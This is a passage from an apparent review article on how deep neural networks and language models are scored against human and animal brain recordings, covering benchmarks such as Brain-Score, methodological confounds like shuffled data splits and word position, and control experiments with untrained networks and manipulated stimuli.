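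Schrimpf and colleagues then found that models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44. Performance on other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Models with high brain scores were also better at predicting how long about 180 other people spent reading each word of a story (r = 0.65). The researchers inferred that the human language system is itself optimized for prediction in order to extract meaning efficiently.

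This inference is weaker than the scores themselves. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the differences between models, and it was significant in only two of the three datasets. The 43 models also differed in size and architecture, and several scored well above chance even with random weights. The researchers compared existing models because retraining many models on many tasks would have cost too much. They acknowledged that engineers had developed these architectures with next-word prediction in mind, which makes it hard to isolate the task's contribution.

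### What Brain-Score ranks

As results accumulated, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) argued that every model of vision should be tested on every available dataset and have to account for findings from many laboratories together, because a model that fits one experiment may fail on the next. Their example was Brain-Score, a platform that began as Schrimpf's doctoral project. According to MIT Quest's *brain score* page, researchers can now upload vision and language models and compare them with brain activity and human choices across dozens of datasets.

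*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein et al., 2024) describes the results for vision as a table with a row for each model and a column for each measure, including neural, behavioural and engineering benchmarks. Brain-Score's leaderboard ranks models by their average score across all benchmarks, on the view that the best model of a domain should explain all the data.

An average score rewards breadth but hides where each model does well. A model that scores 0.6 on V1 and 0.2 on IT ties with one that scores 0.2 on V1 and 0.6 on IT, although a researcher interested in object recognition would want only the second. The platform does publish the separate scores. Different alignment measures also ranked models inconsistently in two 2024 studies cited by Höfling and colleagues, including one by Ahlert and colleagues. The platform's organizers have looked for its weak points,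 and the Brain-Score (2024) competition awarded prizes to benchmarks on which the leading vision models did badly.

### Another brain as the yardstick

A leaderboard ranks models but doesn't show how high a score a model would need to count as brain-like. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should resemble a brain as closely as one brain resembles another. Their test extends Turing's, which compared a machine's behaviour with a person's, by also comparing internal activity.

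The procedure begins with any measure M of the match between two sets of recordings, such as an encoding score or the correlation between two RDMs. The researcher applies it to every pair of brains and then to the model paired with every brain:

Δ_brain = { M(X_i, X_j) for every two different brains i and j }

Δ_model = { M(X_m, X_i) for every brain i }

where X_i is the activity recorded from brain i and X_m is the activity of the model, for the same stimuli. A statistical test then compares the two sets of values. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model is not systematically farther from the brains than they are from one another. A model of a whole organism has to pass on behaviour too, but a model of a single area need not.

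This standard is usually lower than a noise ceiling based on repeated measurements of the same brain, because individual brains differ. Suppose the ceiling for an area is 0.8, but one monkey's recordings predict another's at only 0.6. A network that scores 0.57 has reached 71% of the ceiling and 95% of the brain-to-brain score. The ceiling alone suggests a large gap that a better model should close, while the comparison with other brains suggests little is left to gain on this dataset.

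Feather and colleagues find that models reach about 90% of the brain-to-brain score on well-known benchmarks for macaque IT, mouse visual cortex and some human fMRI data on natural images. Models also come close to that score in rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. Large gaps remain in primate dorsomedial frontal cortex and, under RSA, in human auditory cortex.

However, a poor dataset makes the test easier to pass, because with only a few animals the test has little statistical power to detect a difference. A pass also holds only for the chosen measure. Under an unpenalized linear map, for example, even the two systems of lights in the previous section would be indistinguishable. Feather and colleagues therefore recommend the strictest measure that suits the scientific question.

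### Ties among 47 vision networks

Höfling and colleagues applied this standard to the public dataset of fMRI recordings from people watching short video clips. They divided visual cortex into 19 regions and scored each of their 47 networks on every region. The scores separated weak networks from strong ones. The 26 networks trained on indoor scenes generally scored below the rest. But the scores often didn't show which of the strong networks was best.

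The team repeatedly drew ten participants at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculated the top network's average score each time. Any other network whose average fell within the middle 95% of these recalculated averages counted as tied with the top network. Most regions had several such networks.

The table shows scores for five of the networks, each divided by the average score between pairs of brains. A score of 1 means the network matches a person's brain as well as another person's brain does, on average.

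| Network | What it learned to do | V1, linear | V1, RSA | V4, linear | V4, RSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA 2 (large) | Predict hidden parts of videos | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| VGGT | Estimate depth and other 3D properties | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SimCLR (ResNet-50) | Match altered copies of a picture | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | Match pictures with captions | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
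| ResNet-50 | Name the object in a picture | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

These networks were trained on very different tasks, and some have different architectures, yet under RSA four of the five score within 0.02 of one another in V4. A researcher who tested only CLIP might conclude that V4 organizes its input in a way suited to language, and one who tested only VGGT might conclude that V4 reconstructs the scene in three dimensions. The scores give almost no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

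How well the networks score also depends on whether linear prediction or RSA is used. With linear prediction, the best network's score ranged from 0.79 to 1.33 across regions and was at least 1 in 13 of the 19. Under RSA, no network scored above 0.86 in any region. In V1, for example, V-JEPA 2 scored 1.10 with linear prediction and 0.44 under RSA. One likely reason is that regression can give more weight to the features that matter for V1, whereas RSA uses all the features without reweighting them.

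A network can score above 1 without being more like a brain than another brain is, because the comparison brain's recordings contain noise that makes them worse predictors, while a network's activations contain none. The absolute scores are also low. The 1.10 for V1 corresponds to an R² of 0.17. Höfling and colleagues doubt that small differences in normalized scores mean much when so much variance is unexplained. They suggest another reference, which uses the average of nine people's recordings to predict a tenth person's. This standard is substantially higher because averaging removes much of the noise.

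### Matching a region's whole profile

Because of the ties, Höfling and colleagues added a stricter requirement. Each region of visual cortex resembles some regions more than others. If a layer corresponds to V1, it should resemble the rest of visual cortex as V1 does, matching V1's neighbours closely and areas that respond to more complex features less closely.

Alignment pattern analysis tests this in three steps. The researcher scores how well V1 in one person matches each of the 19 regions in another person, which gives a profile of 19 numbers. Scoring the layer against the same 19 regions gives a second profile. The correlation between the two profiles is the layer's pattern similarity.

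A small example with three regions shows how this can break a tie.

| | Match with V1 | Match with V2 | Match with a higher area | Correlation with V1's profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V1 of another person | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
| Layer P | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Layer Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.96 |

Both layers score 0.5 on V1, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. Layer P has the same profile as V1 at half the strength, while layer Q resembles the higher area more than V1. But correlation ignores overall strength, so a layer that barely matched anything could still have the right profile. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a network to be equivalent to the best one on both the ordinary score and the pattern similarity.

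Brains clearly passed this test. Under RSA, the profiles of the same region in different people correlated at 0.68 to 0.91, with V1 the most consistent. The team also compared the profiles with a map of the nerve fibres connecting the regions, averaged over 1,065 people. V1's profile correlated with its pattern of connections at 0.82, but the agreement was above chance in only six of the 19 regions, so anatomy explains only some of the profiles.

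All the networks fell short of the brain-to-brain level. The V-JEPA 2 networks had the highest ordinary scores overall but low pattern similarity with most regions. Requiring both kinds of match sharply reduced the number of candidates for most regions and usually eliminated V-JEPA 2. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can predict a region's activity well without being a good model of how the region works.

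The profile test is stricter than an ordinary score, and it rules out layers that predict everything equally well. It still does not test what operation a layer performs or what later stages do with its output. Because rotation leaves linear predictions unchanged, the two systems of lights would have identical profiles even though they are used differently.

### Robust language scores without a clear hierarchy

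For language, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested both the scores and their usual interpretation. The data came from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who each listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their own language for about an hour and a half. The researchers scored every layer of a multilingual BERT on 400 regions of cortex and 16 deeper structures.

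The model predicted activity in much the same places in all three languages, including the temporal and frontal language areas. The correlations were small, averaging less than 0.04 in every large-scale brain network, but they were reliable across people. This part of the positive case is now stronger because the match doesn't depend on a peculiarity of English.

The new data did not show the hierarchy reported in earlier studies, including the BERT study by Kumar and colleagues, in which deeper layers best predicted areas farther along in language processing. In most regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly. Each region's best layer was fairly stable when the researchers resampled participants within a language, but the best layers showed no orderly progression from sensory to higher areas and no consistent pattern across languages. GPT-2 gave similar results. Mistral,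 a newer model, showed larger differences between layers but also no orderly progression.

The layers' activity changed steadily with depth, so they were not copies of one another. The researchers suggest that the scores depend largely on information about word meaning that every layer preserves. Consistent with this, FastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence, scored at least as well as BERT overall. Context still contributed something, because in 46 regions BERT's last layer explained variance that its input layer could not, while the reverse was true in no region.

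The researchers also measured how well each layer could identify a hidden word from its context. This ability improved with depth, especially at the last layer, while the brain scores followed a different curve. Prediction therefore does not explain why some layers have higher brain scores than others, though it could still matter to the brain.

These negative findings are not conclusive, because fMRI may be too slow to separate processing stages that occur within a fraction of a second of each other. Some studies with MEG or implanted electrodes have found a hierarchy. BERT also received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, and the story was simple. Longer contexts or harder texts might distinguish the layers better. For now, the evidence for an ordered match between layers and brain areas is considerably stronger in vision than in language.

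### From layers to components

Whole networks ranked against each other differ in many ways at once. If V-JEPA 2 beats ResNet-50, the cause could be its architecture, training task, use of video or amount of training data. None of these is a component of the network, and relabelling every unit inside the networks would not change the ranking.

Scores for single layers come closer to testing functional analogy, but some layer will always score best for each region. Which layer scores best is not very informative when the others score almost as well, as they did in the cross-lingual study. It is more informative when scores rise and fall clearly with depth, as they did for V4 in the network that Yamins and colleagues built.

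Even a clear peak at one layer may not reflect what that layer does. In BERT, each layer revises the numbers it receives and passes them on, so the activity at layer 9 contains much of what the first eight layers computed. Layer 9 could predict a region well because of something layer 3 computed. Comparing a layer with the model's input, as the cross-lingual study did, shows what the layers between them added, but not which layer or attention head added it.

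In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged that their account lacked a detailed mapping from model components to brain anatomy, and noted that researchers still disagree about how the language network divides into parts. GPT2-xl's high score is therefore evidence about the information available in one of its layers. It does not identify any attention head as the counterpart of a brain area, and even the highest-ranked layer of the highest-ranked model can contain a head that contributes nothing to the score.

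## Control experiments with untrained networks and simple features

An untrained GPT-2 has random weights and can't continue a sentence, but its activations predict brain responses to language well above chance. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022) reports that training raised brain scores by only about 50% on average across the 43 language models compared by Schrimpf and colleagues, so the untrained networks scored roughly two thirds as high as the trained ones.

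Pasquiou and colleagues tested this under more even conditions. They used fMRI recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*, and gave all their networks the same vocabulary and at most four layers. They also included a baseline that assigned each word a fixed list of 768 random numbers, and an untrained LSTM. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. In the quarter of voxels with the most reliable responses, the predictions of the baseline and the untrained LSTM both correlated with brain activity at about 0.063. The correlation was about 0.056 for untrained BERT and about 0.047 for untrained GPT-2.

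Schrimpf and colleagues concluded from the scores of untrained networks that a model's architecture contributes substantially to its match with the brain, which would make even the random computations of a transformer somewhat brain-like. The alternative is that the score rewards something trivial. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) notes that an untrained transformer already has a tokenizer (which cuts text into words and word pieces), information about each word's position, attention to earlier words, and many random features. The encoding model's fitted regression can then pick out whichever of these are useful for predicting brain responses.

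The results of Pasquiou and colleagues favour the trivial reading, because the random word lists scored as well as any untrained network despite having essentially no architecture. The word "the" gets the same list every time, so a regression can use one part of the audiobook to estimate how a voxel responds to "the" and predict the same response in another part. The list serves only as a label, and everything the encoding model contains about the brain comes from the brain recordings. Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that untrained transformers do worse because they mix each word with its neighbours, so the label for "the" keeps changing.

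### How shuffled splits leak information

The choice of which responses to hold out for testing can greatly change a brain score. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. In the main set, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the data contain one brain response per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues used a shuffled split, which assigns sentences to the training or test data at random, so the second sentence of a passage could be in the test data while the rest of the passage was in the training data. A contiguous split holds out whole passages.

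Shuffling leaks information because brain recordings are autocorrelated, meaning measurements taken close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. If a voxel was unusually active during sentences 1 and 3, it probably was during sentence 2 as well. Any model with similar features for neighbouring sentences can exploit this.

To find out how much this matters, the team built a set of features that contains no language. Every sentence has its own column, and a blur spreads its value onto neighbouring sentences of the same passage. The second sentence of passage A might have the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in passage A's four columns, and zeros in the columns of every other passage. If a voxel was active during sentences 1 and 3, the regression gives passage A's columns positive weights, which produce a high prediction for sentence 2. But if all of passage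 A is held out, its columns are zero throughout the training data and receive no weight, so the features score zero by design.

With shuffled splits, these features predicted responses to the passages better than GPT2-XL did. For recordings of people listening to stories, the features' R² was about 100 times that of GPT2-XL.

The type of split also changed which layers seemed most like the brain. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A researcher who used the shuffled scores to match a layer to the language network would have chosen one that predicts responses to new passages comparatively badly.

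Similarity analysis needs no split, but autocorrelation can distort it too. In fMRI experiments, the response to one stimulus often overlaps with the response to the next, so researchers use a regression to estimate a separate pattern for each stimulus before comparing them. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed that this procedure introduces structure into the similarity matrix that does not come from the brain's representations. *BrainIAK*, a paper on a brain-imaging software package, explains that this structure arises because slow fluctuations in the signal interact with the timing of the stimuli. If an experiment always shows faces just before houses, and tools much later, the relation between the estimated patterns for faces and houses partly reflects the schedule. A network whose RDM happens to follow the schedule then gets a higher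 score. Cai and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that reduces the bias.

### Unique and shared variance

A simple feature may score as high as a network and still predict a different part of the brain's activity. Variance partitioning tests for this by fitting three encoding models: one with the network's activations, one with the nuisance variables, and one with both. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the network alone reaches an R² of 0.20, the nuisance variables alone 0.18, and both together 0.21. Then

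unique to the network = 0.21 − 0.18 = 0.03

unique to the nuisance variables = 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01

shared = 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17

The network scores 0.20 on its own but adds only 0.03 to what the nuisance variables already predict. The nuisance variables account for the other 0.17, or 85% of its score.

The shared 0.17 also doesn't show that the brain region responds only to the nuisance variables. In an experiment where longer sentences also have more complicated grammar, one voxel might respond to the number of words and another to the grammar. If length and complexity rise and fall together, both voxels behave alike, and either property predicts both of them. No analysis of these recordings can assign the shared part to one property. Separating the two requires sentences in which length and complexity vary independently, such as long simple ones and short complicated ones.

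*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up to the 2024 paper, describes recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface in which activity at many sites rises from the first word of a sentence to the last. Earlier research linked this rise to the construction of the sentence's meaning. A variable that encodes only word position also predicts the rise, so removing everything that position can predict might remove part of the language processing that the researchers want to study.

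The unique share can be too large if the nuisance variables are incomplete. For example, if a voxel's response levels off in long sentences, a linear effect of word count would miss this, but a network might capture it. The share can also be too small, because adding the 1,600 features of a GPT2-XL layer to a regression with a few hundred sentences can make its predictions worse. Feghhi and colleagues reduced this second problem by giving small sets of features their own ridge penalty and by using the best-performing combination of features for each voxel.

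With shuffled splits, closeness in time accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the passage experiments and 62.7% in the other. Some of this shared variance may still reflect language, since sentences from the same passage are close in topic as well as in time.

### Sentence length, position and single words

Feghhi and colleagues then tested the untrained network again using contiguous splits. In the passage data, two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, predicted brain activity better than untrained GPT2-XL. These features accounted for 98.4% of the variance the network explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. Adding the network to the two features did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel.

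The team also worked out how a network with random weights can contain information about sentence length and position. GPT-2 passes numbers through a function called GELU, which pushes most negative values close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Random inputs that average zero therefore come out with an average above zero. The researchers summed the network's activations over the words of each sentence, so the total grows with sentence length. If the average is 0.3 per word, the total is 3 for a ten-word sentence and 6 for a twenty-word sentence. GPT-2 also adds a list of numbers to each word that depends only on where the word stands in the text. These lists are random before training, but they are the same for every passage, so the opening sentences of different passages get similar activations.

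The architecture contributes only a word count and a position marker to the untrained score. This undercuts a proposal by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which Hadidi and colleagues discuss, to think of language processing in the brain as an untrained encoder that feeds a trained decoder.

For the trained network, Feghhi and colleagues started with the two simple features and added more complex ones step by step. The table shows how much each set of features accounted for of the variance that trained GPT2-XL explained.

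| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed list of numbers for each content word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus separate lists for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The second row shows the largest gain in both experiments. Understanding word meanings is part of understanding language, so they are not a nuisance variable, but this row requires almost no use of context. The researchers had replaced pronouns with the nouns they referred to, but the results were similar (85.4% and 90.1%) when they left the pronouns in place and used GloVe, a standard set of fixed word vectors.

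Attention heads move information between words. If features that treat each word separately can account for 80 to 90% of a layer's score, the score offers little evidence about what the layer's heads do. The heads may still contribute to the score through the variance the layer shares with those features, but the score can't show that they do.

### A wider re-analysis

Hadidi and colleagues extended the tests to 45 models, 36 of them from the original 43. They compared three ways of turning a network's word-by-word activations into one list per brain image: taking the activations for the last word or word piece, averaging, and summing. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL did not predict significantly better than closeness in time with any of these methods in any dataset.

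With contiguous splits, several of the original findings disappeared. Models like GPT-2, which see only earlier words, no longer consistently outperformed models like BERT, which also see later ones. In the passage data, the apparent advantage of GPT-2-type models depended on the extraction method. They did significantly better in 51.1% of pairwise comparisons when the researchers used the last word piece, but in fewer than 10% with the other methods. Among models that use context, next-word prediction no longer correlated with brain score. That correlation had been the main support for the idea that the human language system is optimized for prediction.

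In all three datasets, fixed word lists scored lower than every model that uses context, which matches one of the original findings. However, a baseline using only position and word rate did about as well as the contextual models in the electrode data and better in the story data.

| Recordings | Simple features | Share of trained GPT2-XL's explained variance | Places where adding GPT2-XL helped significantly |
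| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fMRI, passages | Position, word rate and GloVe | Over 85% | About 3.4% of voxels |
| Electrodes, sentences | Position and word rate | Over 80% | About 4.7% of electrodes |
| fMRI, stories | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% | None of 60 regions |

The results were similar for three other trained models, including one from the Llama family. For untrained GPT2-XL, position and word rate accounted for over 98% in every dataset.

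The team also built features meant to isolate grammar by averaging GPT2-XL's activations over many sentences with the same structure but different content words. In the passage data, position and word rate accounted for over 80% of the variance these features explained. This dataset is therefore poorly suited to finding a brain counterpart of a grammatical component.

*Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, the first version of the follow-up, circulated in 2025 and concluded that theoretically interesting connections in the three datasets arose largely from fragile methods and overlooked confounds. The published version attributes some apparent alignment to these problems and adds that many studies avoid them. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of other datasets, and only one used shuffled splits.

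In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) had urged them to make this distinction. Nastase agreed that shuffled splits are wrong for this kind of data, but called the three datasets small and odd, and their texts mostly simple. Larger studies with contiguous splits find that models that predict the next word better also have higher brain scores. Nastase also worried that the localizer might miss the most informative voxels, because it selects areas that respond strongly to all sentences, while encoding models depend on differences between sentences.

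Nastase has a stake in this as a co-author of the BERT study by Kumar and colleagues. That study used contiguous splits and included phonemes, phoneme rate, word rate and silence as separate nuisance variables. The leak therefore can't explain its scores for attention heads, and a simple effect of word rate is unlikely to explain them. But the nuisance variables did not include position in the story. Other researchers have found a positional signal in the first 100 seconds of stories, and Hadidi and colleagues think it may be present in story datasets generally.

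Hadidi and colleagues accept most of these limits. They add that small, noisy datasets disadvantage large networks relative to simple features, and that the percentages they report become unstable when a network explains almost nothing, as in the story data. Their results therefore undermine conclusions drawn from these three datasets much more than the claim that language models can predict brain activity.

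### New levels of Super Mario

Even a contiguous split may test an encoding model on material very similar to its training data. *Brittle Brain Encoding* (Harel, Paugam and colleagues, 2025) examined this with fMRI recordings of five people playing *Super Mario Bros.* for a total of 84 hours. The team trained a four-layer network to play 20 levels of the game, then replayed the participants' games and compared three sets of features: the third layer of the trained network, the same layer of an untrained copy, and the contents of the game console's memory, compressed to the same number of features.

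On new games from the 20 familiar levels, the trained network, the untrained network and the console's memory all predicted brain activity well, with R² peaking at about 0.3 in areas involved in vision and attention. The trained network did best for almost all participants, followed by the untrained network and then the memory, but the differences were small. The memory contains everything about the state of the game, in a form that no one would expect to find in a brain.

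The researchers held out two levels. All three scores fell sharply on these levels, and for most participants the fall was larger than any difference between the three. One plausible reason is that every game on a given level shows the same scenery and obstacles in the same order. An encoding model can then associate particular places in a level with particular brain responses, much as it can use random word lists as labels, but these associations don't help it predict responses on a new level.

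The drop doesn't rule out every similarity between the trained network and the brain. Networks trained this way often fail after small changes to a game, so one that played new levels well might also predict brain activity on them better. The scores also remained highest in the same areas. But the test shows that an R² of 0.3 on familiar material can't distinguish between a network that has learned to play and a copy of the console's memory.

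### Four gates at once

Jia combined several kinds of control in a framework called L-PACT, published in May 2026. It uses three public datasets of brain activity, recorded with implanted electrodes while people watched films or listened to a podcast, and with MEG while others listened to stories. A comparison between a network and a brain has to pass four tests, or gates.

| Gate | What the network's features must do | Looked positive under a looser rule | Passed |
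| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive | Predict held-out activity better than simple features and the strongest control | 196 of 414 | 0 |
| Relational | Match the pattern of relations among recording sites better than the strongest control | 1,224 of 2,304 | 0 |
| Mechanism stripping | Lose accuracy selectively when one quantity, such as a word's unexpectedness, is removed | 2,710 of 4,320 | 0 |
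| Reliability | Come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings | 809 | 0 |

The controls include random features with as many dimensions as the real ones, random features with the same autocorrelation, the network's own features shifted in time, and features computed from scrambled text. The final decision multiplies six values, each of which is 0 or 1:

G = g₁ · g₂ · g₃ · g₄ · c · ρ

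The four g's stand for the gates, c for surviving the strict controls, and ρ for replication. Failing any one of these makes the result 0, and all 146 combined comparisons came out as 0.

A test that nothing passes may be too hard, so Jia checked whether it could detect a match known to exist. Artificial data with a strong signal built in passed all four gates. For the film recordings, Jia treated activity from one session as if it came from a model and compared it with another session. It passed the relational gate in all nine summaries. In the podcast recordings, one person's brain activity failed the same gate when compared with another's. Neither comparison covered the predictive or mechanism-stripping gates, so only the artificial data has passed the complete test.

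The "0 of 146" result is also narrower than it appears. The MEG dataset supplied 134 of the comparisons, and the largest network had under two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. More importantly, only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity, so in most cases there was no successful prediction for the controls to explain. L-PACT usefully states what a strong claim requires, but its first result provides little evidence about studies in which networks predict well.

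In June 2026, Jia reported a more favourable analysis of the same three datasets with eight small models. Of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and language-related quantity, 67 passed a predictive test with strict controls: 38 in the film recordings, 29 in the podcast recordings and none in the MEG recordings. All 67 involved one of two quantities, which track shifts in meaning from word to word and the updating of context, and none involved grammar or how unexpected a word is.

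These are the best candidates for effects that survive strict controls in this data, but they are local. Averaged over participants, the models scored below the strongest control in all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.07. That comparison is harsh, since the best of many noisy controls will often score well because of luck. But even before any comparison with controls, the average correlations with brain activity were close to zero (0.006, 0.000 and 0.003), and about half of the individual scores were positive, as expected by chance. Eighteen of the 67 came from the layer that represents words before any attention head has acted, so the heads can't be responsible for those.

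### What training adds

Comparing a network before and after training gives stronger evidence that scores reflect more than nuisance variables. In Pasquiou and colleagues' study, training raised the correlation with brain activity by 0.015 for the fixed word lists, 0.031 for the LSTM, 0.044 for BERT and 0.045 for GPT-2. The two transformers had the lowest scores before training, and training nearly doubled them. The researchers held out entire ten-minute sections of the audiobook so that neighbouring moments could not leak between training and test data. They did not add nuisance variables to the encoding models, but an untrained network already carries some of the same information about timing and position, so subtracting its score partly controls for them.

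Pasquiou and colleagues also mapped the tenth of voxels in which each network gained most from training. Three quarters of these voxels were the same for the LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT, and this shared area had only an 18% overlap with the area where untrained networks scored highest. This suggests that training did more than improve the networks' labels for repeated words, since better labels would be expected to help mostly where the labels already worked. The gains appeared in regions where the LSTM, which uses context, also predicted better than fixed word lists did. Pasquiou and colleagues conclude that these regions process words in context.

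Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, followed 32 architectures through 100 stages of training. The untrained networks had small but reliable brain scores, with correlations of 0.019 in fMRI and 0.018 in MEG. Brain scores rose with the networks' ability to predict words from context, with a correlation of 0.57 in fMRI and 0.77 in MEG. According to Hadidi and colleagues, the same study found that the two can eventually diverge as training continues. Pasquiou and colleagues found no simple relation between word prediction and brain scores in their own networks, so better word prediction does not reliably mean a higher brain score.

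Other methods give similar evidence for an effect of training. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a version of BERT whose units form a map, with similar units close together. After training, its main patterns of activity aligned significantly with those of the brain's language network, and much less with those of motor areas. The untrained version showed some alignment with the language network, but it varied widely between participants and was not significant. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that correlations between models and fMRI responses persisted with fewer dimensions and with new similarity measures, and that they were specific to models trained on human language.

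An untrained network is a weak control for the effect of learning language, because it has not learned anything. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* uses a closer control, transformers trained on computer code, which also has strict sequences and nested structure. If learning such abstract structure were enough, transformers trained on high-level programming languages should match the brain's language network better than those trained on low-level ones. If the match depends on natural language, the transformer trained on English should match better than all of them. The results favour natural language. The study includes similarity analyses without a fitted regression, which makes surface features of the text less likely to inflate the scores.

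## Experiments on structure in the stimuli

If a trained network still predicts brain activity better than an untrained one after researchers hold out whole stories and account for word rate and position, the score reflects something the network learned. But the network and the brain may be alike only in that both track regularities in the same material. Many properties of photographs and stories occur together. For example, things with fur usually have eyes, and "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock". If the network responds to one property and the brain to another that accompanies it, the score still rises. To test this explanation, researchers have changed the stimuli, replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, and trained networks on different material.

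### When shape and colour go together

One hypothetical system responds only to shape, giving 0 for round foods and 1 for long ones. Another responds only to colour, giving 0 for red and 1 for yellow. A researcher can compare the systems on either of two sets of food.

| Matched set | Shape | Colour | Mixed set | Shape | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato | 0 | 0 | Tomato | 0 | 0 |
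| Cherry | 0 | 0 | Grapefruit | 0 | 1 |
| Corn cob | 1 | 1 | Red chilli | 1 | 0 |
| Banana | 1 | 1 | Banana | 1 | 1 |

In the matched set, every round food is red and every long one is yellow, so the two systems have identical RDMs, which correlate at 1. In the mixed set, shape and colour vary independently, and the correlation falls to −0.5 even though neither system has changed.

An encoding model has the same weakness. A regression fitted on the matched set predicts the shape system perfectly from the colour system, and its predictions also hold for new items such as a strawberry-red ball or a yellow pencil. Testing on held-out stimuli from the same collection therefore offers no protection. The regression fails only on foods like the grapefruit and the chilli.

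With two groups of foods, any feature that separates the groups produces this match. With many groups, the features must also agree on how far apart the groups are. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this agreement a second-order confound. In the paper's example, one system responds to how a surface reflects light and another to overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are similar in both respects, while dogs and light bulbs differ in both.

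They began with two formulas for the similarity of stimuli i and j:

k₁ = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

k₂ = (x_i · x_j) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

where x_i and x_j are the positions of the stimuli on a plane and σ sets how fast similarity fades. The value of k₁ depends on the straight-line distance between the stimuli, and k₂ on the angle between them as seen from the origin. For a made-up set of birds and bicycles, in which distance and angle rose together, the two tables of similarities correlated strongly. For dogs and aeroplanes from the same plane, they correlated weakly.

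The team then trained copies of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on small photographs from ten categories. The ordinary network saw unaltered photographs, while the others saw photographs with an added pixel whose location indicated the category. These networks learned to rely on the pixel completely, classifying perfectly when it was present and close to chance when it was absent. In one version, the researchers put the pixels for two categories close together if the ordinary network treated those categories as similar. The RSA score between this pixel-reading network and the ordinary one came close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel locations were unrelated to the ordinary network's category similarities or reversed them.

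A similar experiment used recordings from macaque IT cortex and added a small patch to each picture, positioned according to the monkeys' RDM. A network that relied on these patches, which the monkeys had never seen, matched IT as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures did.

The researchers got these matches by using the target RDM to decide where to put the patches. In their last simulation, they used only the ordinary hierarchy of categories. They placed pixels for animate things near one another and far from pixels for inanimate things, and pixels for faces closer to one another than to pixels for bodies. The resulting network matched responses in human IT as well as a network trained on natural images did, and better than a network with randomly placed pixels.

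This last result makes the problem plausible for real photographs, because colour, texture and outline probably all follow the category hierarchy to some extent. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that any published score arose this way. It would be difficult to identify which feature was responsible in natural images.

A defender of RSA could reply that a representation is a pattern of similarities, so two systems with the same RDM represent the world alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the agreement may vanish with another set of stimuli, as it does in the mixed set of foods. The definition also leaves open whether vision identifies objects by their shape or by something else, which neuroscientists want to know. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers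 and colleagues propose manipulating the images for theoretical reasons, which in the food example means testing the grapefruit and the chilli.

### What lies behind similar judgements

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for such differences in natural photographs. They compared VGG-16 with human judgements rather than brain activity. People had seen three objects at a time and picked the odd one out, producing 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. The researchers simulated 20 million such choices for the network, each time finding the two images with the most similar activations and counting the third as the odd one out.

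They then searched for a small number of properties, or dimensions, that could reproduce each set of choices. Every object received a value of zero or more on each dimension, and most values were close to zero. The search produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The similarity tables built from these dimensions correlated at 0.55, which would ordinarily count as moderate alignment.

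Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from the network, classed most of the human dimensions as semantic, such as being an animal or a food. They classed more of the network's dimensions as visual, such as being round or green, or as a mix of the two. Even the best-matched pairs of human and network dimensions differed in content. The network's counterpart to the human "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh, and its counterpart to "string-like" included things that were not string-like.

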